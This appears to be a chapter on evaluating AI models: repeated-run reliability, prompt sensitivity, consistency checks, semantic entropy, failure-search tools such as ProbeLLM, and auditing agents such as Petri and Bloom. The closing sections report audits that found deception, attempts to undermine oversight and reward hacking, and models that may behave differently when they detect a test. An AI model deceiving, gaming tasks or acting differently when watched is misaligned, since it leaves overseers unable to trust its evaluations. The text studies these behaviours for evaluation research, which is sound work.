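Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave agents 507 business tasks, such as processing a refund or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and completed 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 runs, a measure called pass^20. If it had had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%, so its failures were concentrated in some of the tasks.

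Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, succeeded in 51.7% of single runs. It completed 11% of the tasks on every run, 78% on some runs and 11% on none. Its failures are much more random than those of Claude Opus 5. Retrying is still not an easy fix, because a failed attempt may already have changed a customer's records. Across 14 models, an average of about 10% of failures were runs in which the agent had made the wrong change.

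Averages can hide these changes. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that of 24 tasks that passed at least once in five runs, only 12 passed all five times. When runs were repeated, some recorded passes became failures and some recorded failures became passes, so the average score barely changed. Rerunning only the failed letters would miss any passes that become failures, so the hospital can't measure its model's stability that way.

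Coding agents show a similar drop. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), scores fell by a factor of two to three between pass@3 and pass^3.

More capable agents aren't necessarily more consistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tested 15 models released over 24 months, running each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. Consistency of outcomes remained low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their runs can differ more.

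Evaluators need many tasks as well as many runs. Twenty runs of 50 tasks produce 1,000 results, but they cover only 50 tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore treats variation between tasks separately from variation between attempts. When comparing two versions of an agent, evaluators should also compare results on each task, because pass^k can stay the same while the agent becomes more reliable on some tasks and less reliable on others. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses paired statistical tests to find these changes.

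### Changes in wording and format

A model's answers can also change when someone rewrites a question without changing its meaning. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found accuracy differences of up to 76 percentage points between equivalent prompt formats. It also cites a study of 20 models and 39 tasks, which found that paraphrasing the instructions could change which model ranked higher. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that changing only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt shifted accuracy by as much as 30 points.

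Some of these differences come from the grading. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They attribute much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording to rigid scoring, such as programs that accept only one phrasing of an answer. Evaluators should rule out correct answers marked wrong before they conclude that a model is sensitive to wording.

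Better grading doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* also gave each agent five paraphrases of every task. Some models were much more sensitive to the paraphrases than others, although most coped well with simulated technical faults such as failed tool calls. The study's measure may understate the problem. It divides accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the original wording, so an agent gets a perfect score if rewording makes it fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed.

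Evaluators can easily mistake random variation for an effect of wording. If a model has an 80% chance of being right under either of two wordings, single runs of each will disagree on correctness 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so evaluators have to run each wording several times. Repeating only one wording can hide a real effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on Fraile Navarro and colleagues' asthma case depended entirely on the answer format, but repeated runs in either format alone would have made the model look perfectly stable.

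Researchers can measure these effects, but according to *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026), the mechanism behind them is still poorly understood.

### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, which presents a benchmark that combines repeated runs with variations of each question. Most people find the tasks simple. In one, the model must say how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

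The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question, called the seed, and three variants that require the same skill but change details such as the names or the picture. The correct answer may change too, so the variants are not just paraphrases. The researchers ran each of the 18 models six times on every prompt, without giving them tools. A language model graded the answers.

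For a family *f* with prompts *j* = 1 to 4, the two main measures are

family pass@k(f) = 1 − Πⱼ (1 − pass@k(f, j))

family pass^k(f) = Πⱼ pass^k(f, j)

The symbol Π means the four values are multiplied together. With *k* = 4, family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right, and family pass^4 is the chance that all 16 are. The researchers average each measure over the 136 families and call the difference between the two averages the Family Reliability Gap. The table shows five of the 18 models.

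| Model | Single run | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 19.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 26.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 89.4% | 76.3% | 41.6% | 58.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 80.1 |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4. Across the 18 models, the gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. Every model had a family pass@4 of at least 98.5%, so the gap varied almost entirely because of differences in family pass^4.

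The single-prompt columns show that the best and worst models fail in different ways. Like model Y, GPT-6.2 Astra has three nearly equal figures, so it fails on almost the same prompts every time. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, pass@4 and pass^4 are 31 points apart, so many of its failures are random. On average over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and the rest from prompts it failed in only some.

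This makes the gap harder to interpret than its name suggests. A model that always solves three prompts in a family and never solves the fourth has a gap of 100 points for that family, although its results never change between runs. One success in 16 attempts at four different questions is also weak evidence that a model can answer the other three, yet Kelly and colleagues conclude from the high family pass@4 that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 on single prompts implies that it almost never solves about 2% of those prompts.

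Some variants may also be harder than their seeds. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 failed runs, compared with 11 for the other three prompts together. The researchers checked that family by hand for ambiguity, but they tested only the seeds on people.

Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the prompts included a picture. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2, one of the tested models, labeled the causes of the wrong answers. A second model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases and attributed 72% of the wrong answers to visual perception, but people only spot-checked the labels.

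Extra reasoning did little to reduce errors on visual tasks. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family pass^4 from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

Because all 16 attempts have to succeed, rare problems also have a large effect. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of its runs. Counting those refusals as correct would have raised its family pass^4 from 63.0% to 67.4%.

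The scores would probably be higher on a random sample of easy questions, because the selection favoured questions that earlier models had failed. The researchers kept a seed only if at least one of five calibration models had failed it at least once in four runs, and they selected the variants in a similar way with seven models. Sixteen of the 18 tested models came out after the researchers had finished collecting the prompts, so the selection didn't target those models directly.

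The researchers kept a family only if at least three of four people solved its seed. People still made some mistakes on the remaining seeds, where they were right 90.8% of the time. Nobody tested people on the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the 92.4%.

### When variation is a defect

Variation is harmless, or even useful, when a task has many good answers. Someone who asks for five opening lines for a story wants five different lines. Different wordings of a factual answer are usually harmless too. If "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct, a test that compares them word for word will report a harmless inconsistency.

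The steps an agent takes can also vary harmlessly, depending on the setting. If auditors need to check how an agent works, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* recommends measuring whether it takes similar steps each time. The paper allows evaluators to leave this out for open-ended creative work.

How much variation an organisation can accept also depends on who sees the output before it takes effect. A programmer can reject a coding assistant's bad suggestion and ask for another, so pass@k is a reasonable measure of its usefulness. Pass@k also suits tasks where a program can easily check each attempt, such as computer-checked proofs. If an agent issues refunds without review, every attempt takes effect, so pass^k is the better measure. According to the same study, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable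 when it works alone.

The hospital's model may explain its decision differently each time, but it shouldn't label the same letter urgent on Monday and routine on Tuesday. Fixing the random seed and the arithmetic would stop the label from changing between runs. However, a letter that the model used to get right 60% of the time could then be wrong every time, even if a doctor sent it again.

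## Finding errors without an answer key

Specialists labelled the invented hospital's 2,000 test letters, but nobody labels the letters that arrive afterwards. For some tasks, nobody can supply the right answers. A forecast about 2028 can't be checked yet, and people can't reliably grade single moves by a chess program that plays better than they do. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is right. Evaluators can still find errors in such cases by comparing a model's outputs with each other.

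### Checking a relation instead of an answer

Metamorphic testing is one way to find errors without an answer key. It dates from 1998, and *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces it to the computer scientist Tsong Y. Chen. The tester changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct output, runs the program on both versions, and checks whether the two outputs are related as expected. For example, a program that squares numbers must give the same result for 7 and −7. If the results differ, at least one is wrong, and the tester can tell without knowing what 7² is.

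If a clerk prints and scans a typed letter, the model's label should stay the same. If the clerk adds a sentence about sudden loss of vision, the label may change from routine to urgent, but never the reverse. Neither test needs a specialist to label the letter, so the hospital can run both on any letter it has.

Researchers began testing language software this way around 2018. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a general method called CheckList, which has three types of test. The table gives an example of each, with the failure rate of Google's commercial model for judging whether a text is positive or negative.

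| Test type | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Minimum functionality:** simple cases with a known answer | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" should not be negative | 90.4% |
| **Invariance:** the output should not change | Replace "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline | 20.8% |
| **Directional expectation:** the output may change in only one direction | Add "You are lame" to a tweet, which should not make it more positive | 34.6% |

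Only the last two types of test work without an answer key. The failure rates are out of date, since Ribeiro and colleagues tested the commercial models in November 2019. The Microsoft team responsible for a similar product also used CheckList and, in about five hours, found many bugs that its own extensive testing had missed.

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) measured how well metamorphic tests work on language models. They collected 191 relations from earlier papers and applied 36 of them to GPT-4 and two open models, in about 560,000 tests. The outputs broke the relation in 18% of tests. In one of these failures, GPT-4 correctly answered that a description of a man left open whether a statement was true, but after a paraphrase it answered that the statement followed from the description.

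Many of the violations were false alarms. The researchers read 967 of them and judged 62% to be real errors. The most common cause of false alarms was a change that altered the input too much or too little, such as a simulated typing mistake that turned "capital" into "apitpul". Some of the other violations were partly random. When the researchers ran every failing test nine more times, only 28% failed on all ten runs.

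The tests also missed about three quarters of the wrong answers, usually because the model made a similar mistake on the original and changed inputs. Cho and colleagues could check the answer to each original input because the datasets came with answer keys. That answer was wrong and the relation failed in about 10% of tests, but in about 27% it was wrong and the relation still held. In another 11%, the original answer was right and the relation failed. Some of these were false alarms, but others were errors on the changed input, which an ordinary test with an answer key would not have included.

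### Answers that cannot all be true

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied the same idea to tasks on which the right answer is unknown or disputed. They write a check as

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

A consistency check tests whether the outputs of a model *f* satisfy a relation *Q* whenever its inputs satisfy a relation *P*. These checks use rules that people can verify even when they can't judge whether the outputs are correct.

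Rotating or mirroring a chess board doesn't change how good a position is for either side if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. Fluri and colleagues tested this on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any human and rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Its rating changed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of 200,000 random positions, or about 180. For each of these positions, at least one of the program's ratings was badly wrong.

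Researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again after changing the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail with the less serious record but granted it with the more serious one. Few lawyers would defend granting bail because of an extra felony, even though they may disagree about who should get it.

Forecasts have to obey the rules of probability. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass this year and, when asked separately, a 55% chance that it won't. These add up to 115% instead of 100%, so at least one is too high, but the check can't show which.

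Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure the size of such a contradiction by the profit that a trader could be sure of making from it. If the model traded at its own forecasts, someone could sell it a $1 bet on each outcome for 60 and 55 cents, pay out $1 whatever happened, and keep 15 cents. The researchers assume a market in which each trade moves the price, which makes the sure profit smaller. For a forecast *p* and a forecast *q* of the opposite, it is

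V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

For forecasts of 60% and 55%, V is about 0.023, above the researchers' limit of 0.01. The trades that earn this profit also move the forecasts to a consistent pair, here about 53% and 47%. But this pair is only a compromise between the model's two answers, and the true chance could be far from both.

Paleka and colleagues used ten checks of this kind. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, exceeded the limit on more than half of the pairs of opposite questions. On questions whose outcomes were already known, forecasters that contradicted themselves less tended to be more accurate, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.85 when all ten checks were combined. The check on conditional probabilities had the highest correlation of any single check, 0.92 on one set of questions. On questions drawn from news articles, however, forecasters that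 did better on the check of opposite questions were, if anything, less accurate.

Making a model more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate, even though the two are correlated. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment but not reliably more accurate. A useless forecaster that answers 50% to every question would still pass several of the checks, including the one on opposites.

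### Semantic entropy

Logical checks require related questions, and someone has to work out how the answers should relate. Semantic entropy requires only repeated answers to one question. It compares them by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers from the model at a setting that allows variation. A second language model then compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. The last step is to calculate the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

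SE = −Σᵢ P(Cᵢ) ln P(Cᵢ)

P(Cᵢ) is the probability that an answer falls in group Cᵢ. The full method calculates it from the probabilities the model assigned to the words in the sampled answers. A simpler version uses the share of sampled answers in each group, so it also works when those word probabilities aren't available.

One of the paper's examples is a question about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. A model sometimes gave the right answer, a mutation called KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. If six of ten answers were KRAS G12C and four were KRAS G12D, the semantic entropy would be 0.67. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

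High semantic entropy is a sign of what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. They tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, and its average AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones was 0.79, where guessing would score 0.5. Entropy calculated from the exact wording scored 0.69.

The method can group answers wrongly. Asked when a television service was launched, a model answered "1998" on one run and "1 October 1998" on others. The method put these answers in different groups and so wrongly predicted a confabulation. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) briefly describes a 2025 variant, semantic nearest neighbour entropy, which uses degrees of similarity instead of separate groups. This should help with such cases.

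Another successor, *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025), uses Bayesian statistics to produce the estimate with much less computation. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) also uses the probabilities the model assigned to its words, which can reveal uncertainty even when all the answers mean the same thing. This method still has difficulty detecting errors that the model makes consistently and with high confidence.

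### Errors that never vary

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the semantic entropy of its answers is 0, just as it is when the model is always right. Tan, Sun and colleagues call this a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's main answer. On these errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54, close to or below the 0.5 expected from guessing, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors.

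This result follows almost directly from the definition, because the researchers selected errors on which the answers agreed. But methods that don't compare answers, such as asking the model whether its answer is true, also did worse on self-consistent errors. In two families of models, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If that continues, checks that compare repeated answers will miss a growing share of errors. Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors may come from misconceptions that are common in the training data, but they did not test this.

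Rewording the question exposes only some of these errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes wrong answers that become right under an equivalent wording from those that recur under every wording. It calls the recurring ones "confabulations", which is nearly the opposite of how Farquhar and colleagues use the word.

Checking answers with a different model may help more. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a detector on the internal states of a second model as it processed the first model's answer. Combining this detector with one for the first model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors in every comparison, by 0.01 to 0.10.

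### False consensus among agents

Some medical AI systems use a team of agents, each with a role such as radiologist or surgeon, that discuss a case and agree on an answer. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined how six such systems reached agreement in 14,400 cases. In 98.4% of cases, agents at some point repeated their first view instead of checking the evidence again. In 28.8%, the final answer relied on an agent's role rather than on the evidence.

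In 5.1% of cases, the system dropped a correct minority view in favour of a wrong majority. In one, an agent acting as a radiologist correctly noticed enlarged ventricles (fluid-filled spaces in the brain) on a scan, but the system sided with two other agents that called them normal. In about another 5.5% of cases, agents gave the same answer for incompatible reasons. Three specialist agents once chose the same option, so their final answers did not reveal that they had used three conflicting rules for cancer staging. The system treated the conflict as a difference in terminology.

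The percentages are probably somewhat too high, because a language model did the auditing and medical experts rejected 48 of the 200 flagged failures they reviewed. The individual transcripts are still good evidence that agents can agree without checking each other's work.

### Errors that a clinician and a model share

Hospitals often rely on a person as the second reader. If the clinician and the model disagree about a letter, someone should look again, because either at least one of them is wrong or the letter is a borderline case. But disagreement can't reveal an error they both make. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes a paired-error audit, done before a hospital starts using a model, to measure how often this happens.

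The audit does need an answer key, but only for a sample of cases. Clinicians record their decisions before they see the model's output, the model gets the same information, and evaluators score both. Amoei and colleagues have not yet carried out such an audit. They illustrate it with made-up figures for 1,000 cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 845 | 60 |
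| **Clinician wrong** | 80 | 15 |

The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases (0.095 × 0.075), but in the example both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many. The model would catch 84% of the clinician's errors (80 of 95), whereas a model with the same accuracy and independent errors would catch 92.5%.

When there are only two possible labels, as at the invented hospital, a clinician and a model that are both wrong always agree, so comparing their answers would miss all 15 shared errors. With open-ended diagnoses, the two might disagree because they give different wrong answers.

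Shared errors are likely because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. They also cite a comparison on 2,133 medical cases in which doctors' errors differed more from language models' errors than the models' errors differed from one another. A clinician may therefore be a better check on a model than a second model.

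Measuring the overlap precisely takes many cases, because shared errors are rare. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected from independence, and treating the audit as inconclusive if the margin of error includes that limit. At the error rates in the example, a clinician and a model with fully independent errors would pass 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000, which is more cases than most hospitals could have experts review.

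The overlap can also grow when the clinician and the model are given each other's answers. In a sample of 58 cases from one trial, the model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, but 3% of the time when it answered first. In another trial, doctors who received wrong recommendations from a language model were 14 to 18 percentage points less accurate, despite 20 hours of training in using AI. A nurse who checks the hospital's letters should therefore decide on each one before seeing the model's label.

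## Using known failures to search for more

The invented hospital has so far tested its model only on letters it already had. It can also create new ones based on the failures it has found. If the model gets a faint scan wrong, a clerk can scan other letters just as faintly, and then slightly darker, to see where the errors stop. Using earlier results to choose the next test is called adaptive testing.

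Some adaptive tests are meant to produce a score. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten evaluations, describes methods that update an estimate of a model's ability after each answer and then pick the question that would improve the estimate most. A search for failures instead picks questions the model is likely to get wrong, or topics nobody has tested yet.

Such a search is more productive when it uses earlier results. In *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), a program that used earlier results found 2.5 times as many failures per question in meeting assistants as random questioning did. A search can also find failures that are new to the people responsible for a product. In *STELLAR* (2026), a search on a navigation assistant found two types of failure that earlier testing had missed, and an expert with seven years' experience of testing such systems judged all the failure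 types realistic. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) reports a similar search on an in-car assistant, which most often failed by ignoring part of a request and sometimes changed settings nobody had mentioned.

As with slices, some apparent weaknesses will be due to chance, especially if an auditor keeps testing until something looks bad. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses statistical tests that account for this. In simulations with science questions, adaptive methods detected a planted weakness in chemistry much more often than fixed sampling plans, and they kept false alarms under control when there was no weakness. But the most adaptive methods needed substantially more test cases.

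### How ProbeLLM chooses a question

Huang and colleagues designed ProbeLLM to search for failures in language models, using questions with definite answers. It starts with benchmark questions that the model got wrong. It then combines a broad search for failures on new topics with a local search that varies a question to see whether the model keeps failing.

ProbeLLM stores each search as a tree, in which every new question branches off from the one that prompted it. Each round has five steps:

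1. ProbeLLM chooses the broad or the local search.
2. It moves down that tree, one branch at a time, until it reaches a question with room for another follow-up.
3. A language model, the generator, writes a new question and works out the answer.
4. The tested model answers the question, and a judge model compares the two answers.
5. ProbeLLM adds the result to the totals for every point on the path it took.

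The first two steps use a rule known as the upper confidence bound (UCB), which gives each branch a score:

UCB(v | u) = E(v) / N(v) + β · √(ln N(u) / N(v))

Here *u* is the current point in the tree and *v* is one of the branches below it. N is the number of tries that went through a point, and E is the number of those that produced a failure. The first term is the branch's failure rate so far. The second is a bonus for branches with few tries, and β sets its size.

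Suppose β is 1 and the current point has had 12 tries. The first branch produced 6 failures in 10 tries, so it scores 0.6 + √(2.48 / 10), or about 1.10. The second produced 1 failure in 2 tries, so it scores 0.5 + √(2.48 / 2), or about 1.61. ProbeLLM chooses the second branch, although its failure rate is lower, because two tries are too few to judge it by. If the tested model answers the next two questions on that branch correctly, the branch's score drops to 1.06. The first branch now scores 1.11, so ProbeLLM returns to it. With β at 0, ProbeLLM would have chosen the first branch throughout.

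In the broad search, ProbeLLM groups the existing questions by topic and prompts the generator with a typical question from each group to write a question unlike these. In the local search, the generator makes small changes to one question, such as replacing a name or a property. In both, the generator can search the web and run Python code to work out or check the answer. If its code fails, it can try up to three more times before ProbeLLM discards the question.

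### Marking where a failure mode ends

ProbeLLM groups failures to find what the wrong answers have in common. For each failure, a language model describes how the wrong answer differs from the right one. ProbeLLM turns the question and this description together into an embedding, because grouping by question alone would mostly sort the failures by topic. A clustering program then looks for dense groups of embeddings and leaves out isolated cases.

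To describe a group of failures, ProbeLLM selects a few typical ones from the group's centre and some from its edge. It pairs each failure at the edge with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. A language model then reads all of these and writes a description of the failure mode.

The nearby successes keep the description from becoming too broad. If several of the hospital's failures are faint scans of letters about diabetes, and the closest successes are clear letters about diabetes, the faint print is a more likely explanation than the topic. ProbeLLM doesn't test the description on every input that fits it, so the description remains a hypothesis.

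### Twelve models and five benchmarks

Huang and colleagues tested 12 models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3.2, Devstral, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, gpt-oss-20b, Granite 4.0, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral, OLMo 3 7B and phi-4. Newer models have replaced these, so the results are better evidence about the method than about current models. For each model, ProbeLLM ran 100 rounds from each of five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, language understanding, programming, everyday situations and common misconceptions. The models got between 31% and 90% of the generated questions wrong.

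The researchers also clustered the failures of four models on the original benchmarks and compared the number of groups:

| Tested model | Groups of benchmark failures | Groups of ProbeLLM failures |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 2 | 11 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 4 | 10 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 4 | 19 |
| **Ministral 14B** | 6 | 18 |

ProbeLLM didn't get more groups simply by finding more failures. For Llama, the groups in each column contain about 240 failures in total. When the researchers clustered equal numbers of failures from the two sources together, few groups contained failures from both. But the embeddings include the text of the question, so a search that deliberately changes topic will tend to produce more groups even if the model keeps making the same kind of mistake.

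ProbeLLM also did better than two earlier methods, AutoDetect and PAIR, on Llama 3.1 8B. Depending on the benchmark, the model got 71% to 90% of ProbeLLM's questions wrong, compared with 38% to 67% of AutoDetect's and 35% to 46% of PAIR's. However, the comparison covers only one weak model, and it is uneven. ProbeLLM started from questions that the model had already failed, whereas the other two started from a sample of benchmark questions. PAIR's developers also built it to get around safety training, not to find wrong answers.

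Huang and colleagues also varied ProbeLLM's settings. Deeper trees led to a higher error rate on four of the five benchmarks, and questions written with web search or code exposed more failures than simple rewording. The balance between broad and local search had no consistent effect on the error rate. They conclude that the two searches complement each other, but they never switched off either search or replaced the selection rule with random choices, so we can't tell how much of the result comes from the rule and how much from a capable generator with good tools.

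### Faulty questions that look like discoveries

A program that searches for failures will also record some of its own mistakes as failures of the tested model. If the generator's answer to a question is wrong and the tested model's is right, ProbeLLM records a failure, raises the score of that branch and writes more questions like that one. The new questions may contain the same mistake, and the clustering program can then group them into a convincing failure mode that the tested model doesn't have.

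Five people checked a sample of ProbeLLM's questions. On average they accepted 93.6% of the generator's answers as correct, and their grading of the tested models always matched the judge model's. Having wrong answer keys for 6.4% of questions makes little difference when the tested model gets most questions wrong, but a large difference when the model is strong. If 64 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and a strong model answers those 64 correctly and gets 2% of the others (about 19) wrong, ProbeLLM would report 83 failures, 77% of them false.

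The choice of generator may affect this too. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 31% of questions wrong on average when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them, and 56% when Llama 3.3 70B did. Llama is the weaker generator, so some of the extra failures may come from errors in its answer keys.

Tests for agents can go wrong in more ways, because they need a working environment as well as a question. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a successor to ProbeLLM, checks every generated task before using it. A reference solution has to pass the task, and an agent that does nothing has to fail it. The program also inspects the grading code, and a separate agent looks for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked solutions. This review caught invalid tasks that had passed the first check.

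ProbeAgent also tests whether an error recurs in "sibling tasks", which keep the suspected cause but change the setting. If an agent analyses a spreadsheet correctly but doesn't save the report, a sibling task might ask it to query a database and save the result in another format. ProbeAgent labels the error "agent behavior" if it recurs in at least two thirds of the sibling tasks, with a minimum of three, and "task-specific" if it recurs in none.

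The agent gets three attempts at each task, and a task counts if the error recurs in any of them. If the attempts are independent, an error with a 30% chance on each attempt would recur in a given task about 66% of the time, and in at least two of three tasks about 73% of the time. The label is good evidence that an error isn't limited to one task, but it doesn't mean that the agent usually makes it.

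ProbeAgent found 1,244 failures across 22 combinations of models and scaffolds and wrote 536 descriptions of failure modes, such as planning an action without ever taking it. People accepted 90% of the descriptions assigned to failures and correctly rejected 83.3% of similar alternatives. But with only about 2.3 failures per description, many of the descriptions have too little support to count as established patterns.

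### Auditing agents

ProbeLLM needs an answer key, and ProbeAgent needs a program or model that can check whether the agent finished the task. Neither is enough to test whether a model flatters its users, deceives them or helps them do harm, because these behaviours can take many forms and depend on the conversation. An auditing agent is a language model that sets up conversations to try to provoke these behaviours, and another model has to judge the result.

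Anthropic's *Petri*, released in October 2025, is a widely used example. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes a situation to try. An auditor model then plays the user and invents the results of any tools the tested model calls. It adapts to the replies and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A judge model scores the transcripts, and researchers can read the most worrying ones. Petri's first trial, on 14 models with 111 seed instructions, found cases of deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people outside the company will see its results as neutral.

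The judge scores each conversation on a written scale. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes one for disguised harmful requests, such as those presented as role-play. A clear refusal scores 1, meaningful partial help scores 5 to 7, and concrete help that someone could act on scores 8 to 10. The score is based on the worst behaviour anywhere in the conversation, so good replies elsewhere do not lower it.

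Petri is designed to discover behaviours, while Bloom, a related tool, measures a behaviour that researchers have already identified. In Bloom's four stages, a model studies a description of the behaviour, writes scenarios that might provoke it, acts them out with the tested model and judges the transcripts (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10.

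To check Bloom, the researchers instructed models to show ten unusual traits, such as flattery, and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom distinguished the two versions for nine traits. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often.

### Can the judge and the auditor be trusted?

Gupta and colleagues also scored 40 transcripts by hand. The best of the 11 judges, Claude Opus 4.1, ranked them much as people did, with a correlation of 0.86. This is encouraging, but the sample had only three or four transcripts for each of 12 behaviours. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions by studying mistakes made by Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which may partly explain why those two did best.

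Even with a good judge, the result depends on the auditor. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to test for reward hacking, here meaning the use of an unintended workaround on an impossible coding task. They gave some auditors a real codebase for inspiration and others transcripts of the tested model on a benchmark for the same behaviour. The table shows average scores from 1 to 10, where higher means more reward hacking. Each average is based on 18 to 20 conversations and three judge models.

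| Auditor | Tested model | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| **Grok 4.5** | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| **Grok 4.5** | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5 could therefore appear almost free of reward hacking or extremely prone to it, depending on the auditor and its materials. The auditors probably didn't learn much about the tested model from the transcripts, because the benchmark's abstract alone produced most of the same increase in scores. They may simply have learned from it how to provoke the behaviour. The transcripts no longer raised the scores when the scenarios for the same behaviour were worded differently. Across the three behaviours in the study, the judges agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63 to 0.75), and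 no humans checked their scores.

The tested model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was real. The judge chose the audit 4.6% of the time when the standard version of Petri ran it. When the auditor could use real codebases, tools and instructions, this rose to 32.8%, below the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. The tested model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not hack significantly more or less often in the more realistic audits.

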